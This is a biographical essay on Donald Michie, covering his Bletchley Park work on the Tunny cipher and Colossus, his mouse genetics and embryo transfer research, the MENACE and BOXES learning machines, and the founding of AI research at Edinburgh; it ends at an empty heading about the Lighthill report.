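# Donald Michie: codebreaker, geneticist and founder of AI research at Edinburgh

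## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park, 1942–1945

Donald Michie (11 November 1923 – 7 July 2007) was a British codebreaker, geneticist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. From 1942 to 1945 he worked at Bletchley Park, the country house where Britain's Government Code and Cypher School worked to break enemy ciphers. He then studied anatomy and physiology at Oxford, received a doctorate in mammalian genetics there in 1953, and did research on mice at the University of London until 1958. He was based at the University of Edinburgh from 1958 until the mid-1980s. There he founded Britain's first artificial intelligence laboratory and, from 1967, held a chair in machine intelligence, his preferred name for the field. He co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in the early 1980s and continued his research into his eighties.

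### From classics to the Testery

Michie left Rugby School in the summer of 1942 with a scholarship to read classics at Balliol College, Oxford, which he meant to take up after the war. He went to Bedford to study Japanese while he waited for his call-up, but the course had already started, so he joined one in cryptanalysis instead, part of a series that supplied recruits to Bletchley Park. Bletchley regularly employed linguists as codebreakers, so a classicist was not an unusual recruit. About six weeks later he was in the Testery, the section under Major R. P. Tester that attacked German teleprinter traffic by hand.

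The date of Michie's arrival is uncertain. His *Curriculum Vitae* gives 1942 as the start of his war service, but other accounts have him setting out for Bedford only in early 1943. The statistician Sandy Zabell, in an essay for the published edition of the *General Report on Tunny* (Good, Michie and Timms 2015, *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park*), writes that Michie reached Bletchley at eighteen, which would mean before his birthday in November 1942. By the middle of 1943 he had moved to a new section under the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman, where he was the first codebreaker to join Newman. He had therefore spent between a few months and most of a year in the Testery. The *General Report*, which Michie compiled in the summer of 1945 with the mathematicians I. J. ("Jack") Good and Geoffrey Timms, is the fullest record of the work itself.

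### How Tunny worked

"Tunny" was Bletchley's name for a cipher machine made by the German firm Lorenz, and for the messages it enciphered. The German Army used it from 1941 for messages between Berlin and its senior commanders. The machine sat between a teleprinter and a radio transmitter, so the operator typed ordinary German and never saw the cipher text.

A teleprinter sends each character as five impulses, each of which is one of two kinds. Bletchley wrote these as dots and crosses, shown here as 0 and 1. The Tunny machine produced a second stream of characters, the key, and added one key character to each message character, impulse by impulse. Two like impulses add to 0 and two unlike impulses to 1. For instance, adding the key character M (00111) to the message character J (11010) gives 11101, which is Q. Adding M to Q gives J again, so a receiving machine with its wheels in the same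 positions recovered the message by adding the same key.

Twelve wheels produced the key. Each had a ring of small cams, and the operators could set every cam to give a 0 or a 1. Five "chi" wheels, with 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, moved on one step after every letter. Five "psi" wheels, with 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59, either all moved together or all stood still. Two "motor" wheels, with 61 and 37, controlled that stop-and-go movement. Each key character was the sum of a chi character and a psi character:

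cipher = message + chi + psi

William Tutte, a young Cambridge graduate in Bletchley's Research Section, worked out most of this structure by January 1942 from a pair of messages that a German operator had sent with the wheels in the same starting positions. Nobody at Bletchley saw an actual machine until the end of the war.

Once the codebreakers knew the machine's design, they still had two jobs. Wheel breaking meant finding the patterns of 0s and 1s on the wheels. Wheel setting meant using known patterns to find where the wheels stood at the start of a particular message. The chi wheels alone had about 22 million possible starting positions. Good and colleagues put the number of possible chi patterns at around 10 to the power 38, after allowing for the rules the Germans followed in making them.

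From July to October 1942 the Testery read nearly every Tunny message by hand. Then the Germans began to take their starting positions from a numbered book, and the Testery could attack only "depths", pairs of messages that shared the same starting positions because of an operator's mistake. In December 1943 the Germans introduced an attachment that made the key depend partly on the message itself, and depths disappeared for a while. From then on Newman's section, the Newmanry, removed the chi part of each message's key using machines and statistics, and the Testery separated the remainder, a sum of German and psi characters, by eye.

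The work suited linguists who could do an unusual kind of mental arithmetic. A full stop took four characters on a German teleprinter (shift to figures, the stop, shift back, space), which Bletchley wrote as 5M89. If the psi wheels stayed on the letter T for all four characters, adding T to each gave JNKH. An experienced codebreaker recognised JNKH as a full stop, then guessed the text on either side of it.

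### The statistical attack

Tutte devised the Newmanry's method in November 1942. It used differencing, a technique Turing had introduced to the Tunny work that July, to track changes from one character to the next. To difference a stream of 0s and 1s, codebreakers wrote 0 where a symbol repeated the one before it and 1 where it differed. Whenever the psi wheels stood still, their differenced contribution was 0 on all five impulses. German operators often typed doubled characters, particularly in punctuation, so the differenced message also had more 0s than chance would produce.

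Tutte added the first two impulses together. In the differenced psi stream, the sum of the two was 0 about 70 per cent of the time. In a sample of decoded messages from one German radio link, the corresponding figure for the plain text was 63 per cent. Adding the two streams gives a 0 when they agree, so the expected share of 0s is 0.70 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.37, or 55 per cent, which is the figure Good and colleagues give. This small bias appears only when the codebreaker has subtracted the right chi characters. At a wrong setting, about half the results are 0.

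Only two wheels, with 41 and 31 positions, affect the first two impulses of the chi stream. That leaves 41 × 31 = 1,271 settings to try instead of 22 million. Suppose the message has 5,000 letters. A wrong setting scores about 2,500 zeros, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × ½ × ½), or about 35. The right one scores about 2,750, seven standard deviations higher. The highest score among the 1,270 wrong settings will usually be near 2,615, so the codebreaker can identify the right setting with confidence. The settings of the other three chi wheels can then be found in the same way, one or two at a time.

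Shorter messages are much harder. With 1,000 letters, the right setting scores 550 and the wrong ones average 500. Zabell calculates that if the codebreaker accepts everything above 525, about sixty wrong settings will get through. At first the Newmanry overestimated the odds that a high-scoring setting was right in such cases. A score four standard deviations above average turns up by chance about once in 30,000 trials, so with 1,271 settings to try, the odds in favour of the setting seemed to be 23 to 1. This considered only how rarely a wrong setting would score that high, not how often the right one would, and the true odds were more like 3 to 1.

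Good did much to fix this. He joined the Newmanry as its third member, after Newman and Michie, from the section where Alan Turing had led the attack on German naval Enigma. He brought Turing's unit for weighing evidence, the deciban, which is ten times the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Good and colleagues explain it with a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row. Each head adds 3 decibans in favour of the coin being double-headed, 60 in all. If the odds beforehand were 10,000 to 1 against, or minus 40 decibans, the total is 20 decibans, or 100 to 1 in favour. Staff could add such scores on paper and drop a doubtful message before wasting hours on it.

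### Colossus and wheel breaking

Making these counts by hand was too slow to be useful, so Newman proposed electronic counters. In June 1943 his section received its first machine, the Heath Robinson, which ran two loops of paper tape against each other, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. The staff then were Newman, Michie, two engineers and sixteen Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service), working shifts in a two-room hut. In the first three months they never set more than three messages in a week. A single letter missing from a tape of 3,000 letters ruined the run, and the staff eventually spent about half their working time on checks.

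Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in north London, thought the two-tape design was poor. In February 1943 he offered Newman a machine that would generate the wheel patterns electronically and need a tape only for the message. People at Bletchley doubted that so many valves could work together reliably, but Flowers and his team built it anyway, on his own initiative. The machine, called Colossus, ran successfully in trials in December 1943. It was first used on real traffic in February 1944 and more than doubled the Newmanry's output.

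Colossus read 5,000 letters a second. One pass through the message in the example above takes about a second, so trying all 1,271 settings takes about 21 minutes. Later models had five counters working at once, which reduces the total to a little over four minutes.

Flowers had designed Colossus for setting wheels, though, and wheels can be set only after their patterns have been broken. Tutte had also devised a method on paper for breaking the first two chi wheels. The codebreaker writes the message diagonally into a grid with 31 rows and 41 columns, one cell for each pair of wheel positions, and enters in each cell the surplus of 0s over 1s. In a message of 5,000 letters, each cell receives only about four letters, so a single entry is weak evidence. But every row should follow either the pattern of the 41-position wheel or that pattern with its 0s and 1s swapped. The codebreaker therefore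 guesses the pattern of one wheel and uses it to add up the rows with the right signs, which gives a pattern for the other wheel. He or she then uses that pattern to correct the first, and repeats the process until neither changes. The method needed a message of about 4,000 letters and a decent first guess.

Michie's main contribution was to the next step, when the Newmanry found that Colossus could improve these rough patterns and break the remaining chi wheels. In the earliest, crude attempts, staff set up a provisional pattern, changed one symbol, and kept the change if the score went up. A quicker way was to put a single cross on an otherwise blank wheel and step it round. On a 26-position wheel, the cross picks out every twenty-sixth letter, about 192 letters in 5,000, and the machine counts only those. Whether the count falls above or below half shows which symbol probably belongs at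 that position. Twenty-six such counts give a draft of the whole wheel, and further runs settle the doubtful places.

Later histories usually credit this use of Colossus to Michie and Good together. Michie writes that he "conceived a modification and extension to the logic of the Colossus". He says the change cut the work of finding each day's patterns from at least several person-weeks to a few person-hours and prompted a "crash programme" that produced nine more machines by the end of the war.

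The 1945 record supports some of this account. Good and colleagues wrote that Colossus "was designed for chi and psi setting, not for breaking", and they date its first use for breaking to February 1944, the month it arrived. Engineers later fitted some machines with a special wheel-breaking panel, after staff complained about having to push pins into the back. There were ten machines by the spring of 1945, which confirms that nine followed the first.

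The General Report on Tunny does not say whose idea it was to use Colossus for wheel breaking, only that "it was soon realised". It does credit Tutte with the statistical method, Turing with the deciban and Newman with the proposal to use electronic counters, and it calls Colossus "entirely the idea of Mr Flowers". Good and Michie were two of the report's three authors, so the omission could easily be modesty. The report also notes that the Newmanry had already used essentially the same method on the Robinson machines, which makes the step to Colossus look smaller than it does in Michie's version.

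The link between the idea and the crash programme is the weakest part of the story. Bletchley ordered four more Colossi in March 1944 and raised the order to twelve at the end of April. The first order came soon after the first wheel breaking, so a connection is possible. But at that time the wheel patterns mostly lasted a month, and breaking them occupied about two Wrens a shift. Good and colleagues stress the growth of the German network, the loss of depths, and the superiority of Colossus over Robinson, which are all reasons to want more machines for setting. Colossus was up to twelve and a half times as fast on chi runs and much more reliable. Daily changes of pattern began in July and covered nearly all the radio links in August. Wheel breaking then became routine work for about eighteen Wrens a shift and, eventually, three of the Colossi. The idea probably mattered more to keeping Tunny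 readable in the last nine months of the war than to the decision to build the machines.

The estimate that the time fell from weeks to hours is Michie's own. It is consistent with the two sections keeping up with daily changes, which they could not have done if the work had taken weeks. But it may overstate the saving. Eighteen Wrens on each of three eight-hour shifts worked more than 400 person-hours a day, which sounds like more than a few hours for each set of wheels, even when spread over all the links in use.

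A claim Michie made in 2002 is a reason to treat his late recollections with care. In a note written with Good, he stated that Tunny would almost certainly have remained unbroken if the Germans had left out the motor wheels. Zabell reworked the problem and found this hard to justify, because without motor wheels the machine would have had a different weakness, open to much the same statistical attack.

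### Turing and Good

Michie traced his interest in thinking machines to Bletchley, and above all to Turing. He dated the start of his computing career to codebreaking discussions with Turing in 1942, and said that talks during and just after the war led to his later work on machine learning, beginning with the matchbox machine MENACE. In interviews he recalled playing chess with Turing, both weak players by Bletchley's standards, and talking about how a machine might play the game and learn from its mistakes.

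These recollections come from decades later, and the date they give is doubtful. Turing left for the United States in November 1942 and returned in March 1943. If Michie reached Bletchley in the autumn of 1942, they had only a few weeks to meet before Turing left. If he came in early 1943, they cannot have met there in 1942. Either way, most of their conversations must have taken place after Turing's return. It is easy to believe the conversations happened, because in February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a computer program could improve itself through accumulated experience, which is the idea Michie remembered discussing. According to Flowers, Turing had no part in designing Colossus, so what Michie learned from him about machines came from conversation rather than from Colossus.

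Michie's friendship with Good is better documented. Good, a Cambridgeshire chess champion who later wrote a well-known paper on ultraintelligent machines, finished the draft of a book on probability in 1946, and Turing, Newman and Michie read it for him. Good and Michie stayed in regular contact until Michie's death. Michie's time among these mathematicians convinced him that he was not good enough at mathematics to make it his subject, but it gave him a grasp of statistics that he could use in genetics. "My whole professional life really was fundamentally affected by those three years," he said in 1995.

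### Secrecy

For almost thirty years Michie could say nothing about this work. The standard practice was to say that one had worked "at the Foreign Office", and the phrase survives in his CV. When he asked British institutions to fund research on intelligent machines in the 1960s, he could not tell them that he had already spent more than a year making one of the first electronic computers do something its designer had not planned. Good, who was similarly constrained, published statistical ideas from Bletchley throughout the 1950s and 1960s, crediting Turing where appropriate, without saying what the ideas had been used for.

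In 1972 Randell asked for Colossus to be declassified, as he describes in *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980). The request failed, though the Prime Minister's office promised a secret official history. The government lifted the general ban on mentioning wartime codebreaking in the spring of 1974, and in October 1975 it released captioned photographs of Colossus. These confirmed a two-page summary that Michie had already compiled from scattered disclosures. The machine's detailed logic, and what Bletchley had used it for, stayed classified. Randell had to rely on interviews with people recalling events from thirty years earlier without documents, and many of them had tried hard to forget.

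Mistakes were common under these conditions. According to the official captions of 1975, Turing's earlier work "had its full influence on the design concept" of Colossus, and for years afterwards books and museums gave him much of the credit that belonged to Flowers and Tutte. The 1945 report could correct these mistakes. In 2000 Michie told a meeting of the British Society for the History of Mathematics in Cambridge that the authorities had agreed to release it. Nobody else in the room had seen it, and the audience decided immediately that someone should publish it.

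## Experiments on mice and on machines that learn, 1946–1968

Michie entered Oxford in 1946 to study medicine instead of classics. He completed the pre-clinical course in anatomy and physiology, then moved into genetics. From 1952 he worked on mice at University College London with his partner, the zoologist Anne McLaren. They ran short of cage space and in 1955 moved across Camden to the Royal Veterinary College, where their neighbour in the Canine Block was the physiologist John Biggers. Biggers later described the work in a memoir, *Research in the Canine Block* (2001). He wrote it for a volume in McLaren's honour and had taken part in much of what he describes, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

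### Inbred and crossbred mice

In the early 1950s laboratories often measured the strength of a drug or hormone by giving it to animals and comparing their responses, a method called bioassay. If the variance in the animals' responses doubles, an experimenter needs twice as many animals for the same precision. The standard advice was therefore to use inbred strains, whose members are genetically almost identical after many generations of mating between close relatives.

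McLaren and Michie checked this advice by injecting mice with the anaesthetic Nembutal and timing how long each one slept. They compared inbred mice, random-bred mice and first-generation (F1) hybrids, the offspring of a cross between two inbred strains. F1 hybrids from the same cross are genetically alike, as are inbred mice of the same strain, but the hybrids carry two different versions of many genes, whereas an inbred mouse carries two copies of the same version. The inbred mice varied more than the outbred ones, and the hybrids varied less than their inbred parents. McLaren and Michie published this in *Nature* in 1954. A few months later Biggers and Peter Claringbold, working in Sydney and unaware of the London experiment, reported the same pattern in the response of mice to oestrogens.

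McLaren and Michie explained the variation among genetically identical animals by arguing that inbreeding weakens an animal's ability to develop normally despite small disturbances. They drew on the embryologist C. H. Waddington, who had argued that any sharp departure from a species' usual environment has a similar effect. This led to the prediction that mice reared in extreme conditions should vary more, even if the conditions are the same for all of them.

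To test it, they and Biggers kept pregnant mice in rooms at 5°C, 21°C and 28°C until the young were four weeks old, weighing the young at birth and every week afterwards. The hot and cold rooms produced smaller litters, and mice from small litters tend to be heavier, so the team adjusted both the weights and the variances for litter size. After these adjustments, weights within a litter varied more in the hot and cold rooms than in the temperate one, as predicted. The difference faded as the mice grew, which the team attributed to the animals adapting. The experiment shows that a harsh but uniform environment can make animals less uniform, but the idea that inbreeding works through the same mechanism remained an analogy.

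In *Nature* in 1958, the three advised researchers to stop using inbred animals for comparative experiments without a good reason. C. K. Chai of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, a centre of mouse genetics, objected in 1960 that variation between animals was the wrong measure, because a bioassay's precision also depends on how steeply the response rises with the dose. Suppose the hybrids have a standard deviation of 8 and a slope of 4, and the inbred mice a standard deviation of 10 and a slope of 8. The error in the estimated potency depends on the standard deviation divided by the slope, which is 2 for the hybrids and 1.25 for the inbred mice, so the inbred mice give the better assay despite varying more. Biggers accepts the point for assays of this kind but maintains that variance is what matters in many other experiments. He also admits that by 2001 laboratory manuals seldom mentioned the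 work.

### Embryos and foster mothers

The second line of research began with a difference between two strains of mice in the number of lumbar vertebrae, the bones of the lower back. Almost all C57BL mice have six, while most C3H mice have five. Ordinary breeding cannot easily show whether the mother's influence comes through the egg or the womb, because the same female supplies both. McLaren and Michie separated the two by moving C57BL embryos into C3H foster mothers. Hogan (2001) recounts in her interview with McLaren, in *From Embryo to Ethics*, that most of the young developed five lumbar vertebrae, like the foster mother's strain. The embryos' genes had not changed, so the cause had to lie in the womb.

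It was the first report that the womb could alter the number of vertebrae in a mammal. Nobody knew the mechanism when Hogan wrote, but *Regulation of posterior Hox genes by sex steroids explains vertebral variation* has since traced the effect to sex hormones acting on Hox genes, which control the body's layout from head to tail. Hogan also remarks that later scientists paid more attention to the technique than to the question it had answered.

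That technique was already decades old. *Embryo transfer* (Lonergan, 2024) recalls a 1991 conference that marked the centenary of the first published transfer in a mammal. McLaren and Michie made it reliable enough to use on large numbers of mice, and in 1956 they published a detailed study of what helped transferred eggs to implant and survive. That same year Wesley Whitten, in Canberra, reported growing eight-cell mouse embryos in a dish to the blastocyst stage, when they are ready to implant. Biggers repeated this next door, McLaren transferred the embryos, and in 1958 she sent him a telegram: "Four bottled babies born!" They had used strains with different eye colours, so there was no doubt whose young these were. McLaren and Biggers wrote the paper, and Michie's contribution was the transfer method he had helped to develop.

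Valsala Narayanan (2026), in *Biology in machine intelligence*, a study based on Michie's papers at the British Library, describes the embryo research as laying foundations for human in vitro fertilisation (IVF). That is fair for the last stage of the procedure, when a doctor places an embryo grown outside the body in a womb. The earlier stages have a different history. Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, describes how Edwards, who won the 2010 Nobel Prize for IVF, did his own experiments on inducing ovulation and ripening eggs, following precedents set by Gregory Pincus and M. C. Chang. The influence of the embryo research is clearer in mouse genetics, where laboratories need embryo transfer to produce genetically altered animals. Embryo transfer is also now routine in cattle breeding, and Lonergan reports that embryos produced in the laboratory outnumber those flushed from hormone-treated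 cows by four to one. The International Embryo Transfer Society gave McLaren and Michie its Pioneer Award jointly in 1988 for their work in the 1950s.

McLaren told Hogan that Michie had influenced her more than any other scientist, and she credited Bletchley with his grasp of statistics and experimental design. He became a senior lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh in 1958. Two years later he brought the same skills to his first experiments on machine learning, which had interested him since his wartime talks with Turing.

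### A machine made of matchboxes

Michie had no easy access to a computer, so he built his learning machine from matchboxes and coloured beads. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and it always played first. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) explains that each box stood for one position the opening player could face, and each colour of bead for one square it could move to. Positions that were rotations or reflections of one another shared a box. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and tilted it forward, so that the beads ran down into a V-shaped partition. The colour of the bead that came to rest at the point of the V gave the move.

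Sources disagree about the number of boxes. Michie gives 287 and says this covers every essentially distinct position. Gardner (1962) gives 300 in his *Scientific American* column, *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, and Chalkdust's *Menace* has 304. If finished games are left out and rotations and reflections are treated as the same, there is 1 position before the first move, 12 before the third, 108 before the fifth and 183 before the seventh. The ninth move needs no box because only one square is left. A complete machine therefore needs 304 boxes, so Michie's 287 looks like an undercount, and Gardner probably rounded.

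Michie started each box with four beads of every colour for the first move of the game, three for the third, two for the fifth and one for the seventh. After each game he adjusted every box that had been used, adding three extra beads of the chosen colour for a win or one for a draw, and removing the played bead for a loss.

The opening box held beads of three colours, one each for a corner, a side and the centre. The table shows how one game changed the chance of repeating a move in that box and in a box for the seventh move, when three squares were still open.

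| Box | Before | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move, 4 beads per colour | 4/12 (33%) | 7/15 (47%) | 5/13 (38%) | 3/11 (27%) |
| Seventh move, 1 bead per colour | 1/3 (33%) | 4/6 (67%) | 2/4 (50%) | 0/2 (0%) |

The same reward therefore has a much larger effect late in the game. Michie intended this, because a move just before a defeat is more likely to have caused it than the opening was. Psychologists had seen a similar pattern in animals, whose most recent actions are reinforced most strongly. The starting numbers were a simple way to share credit and blame among the moves of a game without analysing any of them.

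In its first tournament, MENACE played 220 games against Michie over two days. According to Gardner, it lost easily at first, but it soon opened only in the corner, and after the twentieth game it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound moves, which worked until the machine learned to deal with them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

Gardner concluded that MENACE had become a master player, but the tournament is not enough evidence for that. Two good players always draw at noughts and crosses, so the run of draws is better evidence of skill than the later wins, which depended on Michie's choosing to play badly. MENACE had also played only Michie. Boxes for positions that he never allowed to arise still held their original beads, so MENACE would have moved at random in those positions.

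### What a small game could show

Michie ran a more controlled test on a Pegasus 2 computer, using a program written with the help of D. J. M. Martin of Ferranti, the computer's manufacturer. The program played both sides at about a game a second. Michie set up the test much like a mouse experiment, with duplicate learning trials and a control series in which both sides moved at random. In the control games, the opening player won about twice as often as the second.

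The program used odds instead of beads. Suppose a position offers two moves, with probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. The odds on the first are 2 to 3. If the program plays it and wins, and the multiplier is 2, the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability rises to 4/7. If it loses, the program divides the odds by the multiplier. The multiplier was larger for moves nearer the end of the game because, as Michie put it, a quick defeat carries more "weight of evidence" against the opening than a slow one. Good had used almost the same phrase in the title of his book on probability, which Michie read in draft, and the deciban is also based on multiplying odds.

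When one side learned against an opponent who moved at random, neither of the duplicate runs reached perfect play. Michie blamed rewards and penalties that were too strong, so that the program "jumped to premature conclusions". If a good move is followed by a blunder and a defeat, a heavy penalty can make the program hardly ever try the move again, so it never learns that the move was good. When both sides learned, they were playing at near-expert level after a few hundred games.

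He then changed the program to judge each result against the recent average. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If a player has been averaging −0.5, a draw is better than usual, so the program rewards the moves that led to it. If the average is +0.5, the program penalises the same draw. This lets a beginner learn from draws without teaching a strong player to settle for them.

These experiments established that a machine can learn to play a game well from the results alone. Because the game is small enough to solve completely, anyone can check how good the play is. But as Michie himself stated, the method works only if the choice points are few enough to list one by one. Gardner designed a smaller game, hexapawn, which a machine of only 24 matchboxes learned in 36 games. He found that chess was far beyond any matchbox machine, even on the smallest board that allowed all its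 moves.

MENACE was also limited because each box learned separately, which adding more boxes would not change. A person who discovers the double threat, a move that creates two winning lines at once, can use the idea anywhere on the board, whereas MENACE had to learn it again in every position where it applied. In *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?*, Hocquette and Muggleton (2019) tested a program that learns such general rules. For each learner, they added up how far its results fell short of best play over many games. Their program learned with smaller losses than MENACE and two much later methods that also adjust the value of moves by trial and error. What it learned in noughts and crosses helped it in hexapawn, and vice versa. The comparison was not quite like for like, because they had designed their program to look for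 general rules, but it shows how much a learner can gain from them even in a game this simple.

### BOXES and the balancing pole

Michie's next problem was to balance a pole hinged upright on a cart that runs along a short track. The controller can only push the cart left or right, and it has to keep the pole from falling and the cart from running off the end. Four quantities describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. Each varies continuously, so there is no finite list of possible situations.

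Michie and his colleague R. A. Chambers dealt with this by dividing each quantity into a few ranges and treating every combination as a matchbox. Three ranges for each of the four quantities would give 81 regions, and five would give 625. In each region their program, BOXES, recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it came to favour the push with the better record. It began with no knowledge of the physics, and its only feedback was notice of each failure.

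Michie reports that BOXES found robust ways of balancing the pole, and that industry soon used the method for automatic control, including in a steel mill. The first result matters more for the theory of learning, because it showed that the matchbox idea did not depend on turns, an opponent or a fixed set of positions. However, the designer had to choose the ranges for each quantity. If the ranges are too wide, one region will contain situations that need opposite pushes, and if they are too narrow, there are too many regions to learn. The numbers of ranges multiply, so adding a fifth quantity with five ranges would turn 625 regions into 3,125.

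### Beads as organisms

At the end of his first paper on MENACE, in 1961, Michie suggested picturing the boxes as separate habitats and the beads as a species with several varieties. In each habitat, he wrote, the fittest variety "usually displaces the other and becomes the local type". Valsala Narayanan takes the passage as evidence that Michie regarded MENACE as both a step towards intelligent machines and a geneticist's study of learning as a Darwinian process.

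The analogy with natural selection is close, at least for the Pegasus version. If two varieties of an asexual organism stand in the ratio 2 to 3, and each member of the first leaves twice as many offspring as each member of the second, the ratio in the next generation is 4 to 3. The program made the same calculation after a win. But MENACE had no equivalent of mutation. It could select only among the moves it had been given, because no new colour of bead ever appeared in a matchbox and a colour that had died out could not return.

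Michie and Chambers took the comparison further in a chapter for a book that Waddington edited in 1968, presenting BOXES as a model of how patterns form in living things. They wrote that it shared features with evolution, learning and the development of an embryo. Michie thought that a learning machine that behaved strikingly like an animal might offer a biologist a clue, but he warned against assuming that the animal's body must work the same way. He gave the example of aeroplanes, whose study teaches us about the aerodynamic laws that birds must also obey but not how a bird flies.

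Michie still thought about his programs in biological terms long after he stopped working with mice. In 1977 he wrote to the biologist Sydney Brenner that he regarded his chess endgame programs as "optimisable organisms", and described the latest as a respectable single-celled one. "I never mention biology when presenting this stuff", he added, because the argument did not logically need it. The influence is therefore easy to miss in his published papers on computing. The letter is good evidence of how he saw his work, but not that he would have designed the programs differently without the biology.

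### Was MENACE the first?

Hocquette and Muggleton call MENACE the world's earliest reinforcement learning system. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which rewarded choices become more likely and punished ones less likely. In *Interesting Stuff for Download*, a list of historical documents, the roboticist Rodney Brooks credits Michie's 1963 paper with introducing the term "reinforcement learning".

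The evidence does not support the claim about the name. Michie wrote of "trial-and-error learning" and "reinforcement", but he did not use the phrase "reinforcement learning" in that paper, and he said he had taken his terms from experimental psychology. Marvin Minsky, later a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already applied the word "reinforcement" to machines in his 1954 Princeton thesis, *Theory of Neural-Analog Reinforcement Systems*, which is also on Brooks's list.

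Minsky's work also undermines the larger claim. In 1951 he and Dean Edmonds built a network of about forty artificial nerve cells from vacuum tubes and motors, which simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. When the simulated rat did well, the operator gave a reward that strengthened the connections the machine had just used. By any ordinary definition, this was reinforcement learning in working hardware about ten years before MENACE.

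Arthur Samuel's draughts program is a less clear-cut rival. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published it in 1959, and it became good enough to beat him. *A Checkered Past* (2019), an Oxford thesis on the history of game-playing computers, describes it as the first machine learning program. The program scored positions by adding up weighted features. Samuel fixed the weight of the most important feature, the balance of pieces, and the program adjusted the other weights so that its score for a position agreed better with what it found by looking several moves ahead. Researchers now count this as an early form of reinforcement learning, although the final result of the game mattered much less than it did in MENACE. Unlike MENACE, Samuel's program could use what it learned from one position to play better in others it had never seen, because the same features occur in many positions.

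Michie's MENACE was among the first machines to learn a complete game from wins, draws and losses alone. It kept a separate, adjustable set of preferences for every situation, which is still the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Anyone with enough matchboxes could build the machine and check the method.

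## The Edinburgh laboratory and the Lighthill report, 1963–1984

In 1963 Michie, by then Reader in Surgical Science, set up a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square, Edinburgh. According to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), the university recognised the group as the Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965, with Michie as director, and created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966. Some accounts date the department to 1967, probably because Michie's two co-founders moved to Edinburgh that year.

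Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins came to Edinburgh from Cambridge, where they had hoped to start a brain research institute. Gregory was a psychologist of vision, and Longuet-Higgins was an eminent theoretical chemist who had decided at forty to study the mind. They wanted computer models that would explain human thought and perception, while Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots. David Willshaw, who studied under Gregory and then Longuet-Higgins, told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh (2024) that the three men had "their own agendas" and that the fusion "was good for a time".

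Michie also brought in people from outside. From 1965 he ran a workshop nearly every year and published the papers in a series called *Machine Intelligence*. Bernard Meltzer, an electrical engineer whose Metamathematics Unit worked on automatic proof, edited several of the volumes with him. Austin Tate, later a professor at Edinburgh, recalled in another interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he got his parents to buy him the first volumes for Christmas while he was at school. As an undergraduate at Lancaster he tried to rebuild the Graph Traverser, a problem-solving program by Michie and Jim Doran. He wrote to the group, they helped him, and he joined them as a doctoral student in 1972. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence* (2002), a Computer Conservation Society seminar of pioneers, advertised Doran's memories of an "adventurous and combative atmosphere".

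### POP-2 and memo functions

Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall designed POP-2, a programming language that let people sit at a terminal and get answers as they worked. Most computing in the 1960s meant handing in a stack of cards and coming back later for the result. POP-2 ran on a shared interactive system that Howe calls the second of its kind to open in Britain. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded Conversational Software Ltd to sell the language. Howe thinks the company was probably the world's first AI spin-off, while Tate calls it one of the first. It stopped trading after its development costs outran demand, but universities and firms used POP-2 for a decade or more.

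Michie's own contribution to programming was the memo function, which he described in *Nature* in 1968. A memo function keeps a table of the answers it has computed. When a program calls the function again with the same input, it looks up the answer instead of repeating the calculation.

The Fibonacci numbers show how much computation this can save. The series begins with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and every later number is the sum of the two before it. To find f(20), a simple program computes f(19) and f(18), but computing f(19) also requires f(18), so the program computes f(18) twice. This duplication multiplies for the smaller numbers, and the program makes 21,891 calls in total. With a memo table, it computes each of the 21 values once and answers the other 18 calls from the table.

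Michie regarded this as a kind of learning, since a program with a memo table gets faster with experience. It is learning by rote, as in MENACE's boxes, and does not change the program's answers. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already stored positions that it had evaluated, but Michie made the table a general facility that a programmer could attach to a function without rewriting it. Programmers still use the technique and call it memoisation.

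### FREDDY

The laboratory's largest project was a robot called FREDDY. Tate, who worked on the second version, dates the first to about 1969 and the second to roughly 1970–74. Popplestone, Burstall and Harry Barrow led the programming, and Stephen Salter built much of the hardware. Pat Ambler and colleagues, including those three programmers, described the second version in papers of 1973 and 1975. Its task was to assemble a heap of parts tipped onto a table into something simple, such as a toy car or a set of rings on a peg.

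The hand hung above the table and could rise, fall and turn, while the table moved beneath it. An overhead camera took a picture, and the program picked out each separate shape and described its outline and any holes. It compared this description with models made earlier, when a person had shown it each part in its various positions. If nothing matched, the program treated the shape as a heap of parts. It tried to pull a part free, or pushed the hand through the heap to spread it out, and then took another picture. It laid each part it recognised in a known place. It then assembled the parts by touch, moving the hand until it met resistance.

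Showing FREDDY a new set of parts took an hour or two, and programming the assembly took another day or two. This made the robot versatile, because a factory machine of the period might need rebuilding for a new product. Its main limit was that a person wrote the sequence of assembly movements. The robot decided how to deal with the heap of parts but did not work out how to build a car. Tate's first research post at Edinburgh was on assembly planning for FREDDY, which suggests that the group recognised this limit.

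Tate says that only FREDDY and Shakey, a mobile robot at SRI International in California, were then trying to combine everything an intelligent robot would need. Michie thought the combination was the point. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), he credited the psychologists on the project, above all Gregory, whose dictum was that the "cheapest store of information about the real world" is the world itself. A robot that can look at its table again does not need a complete internal model of it. Gregory may not have coined the saying. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) traces it to a 1968 memorandum by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who was quoting a view from SRI.

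### Lighthill's case

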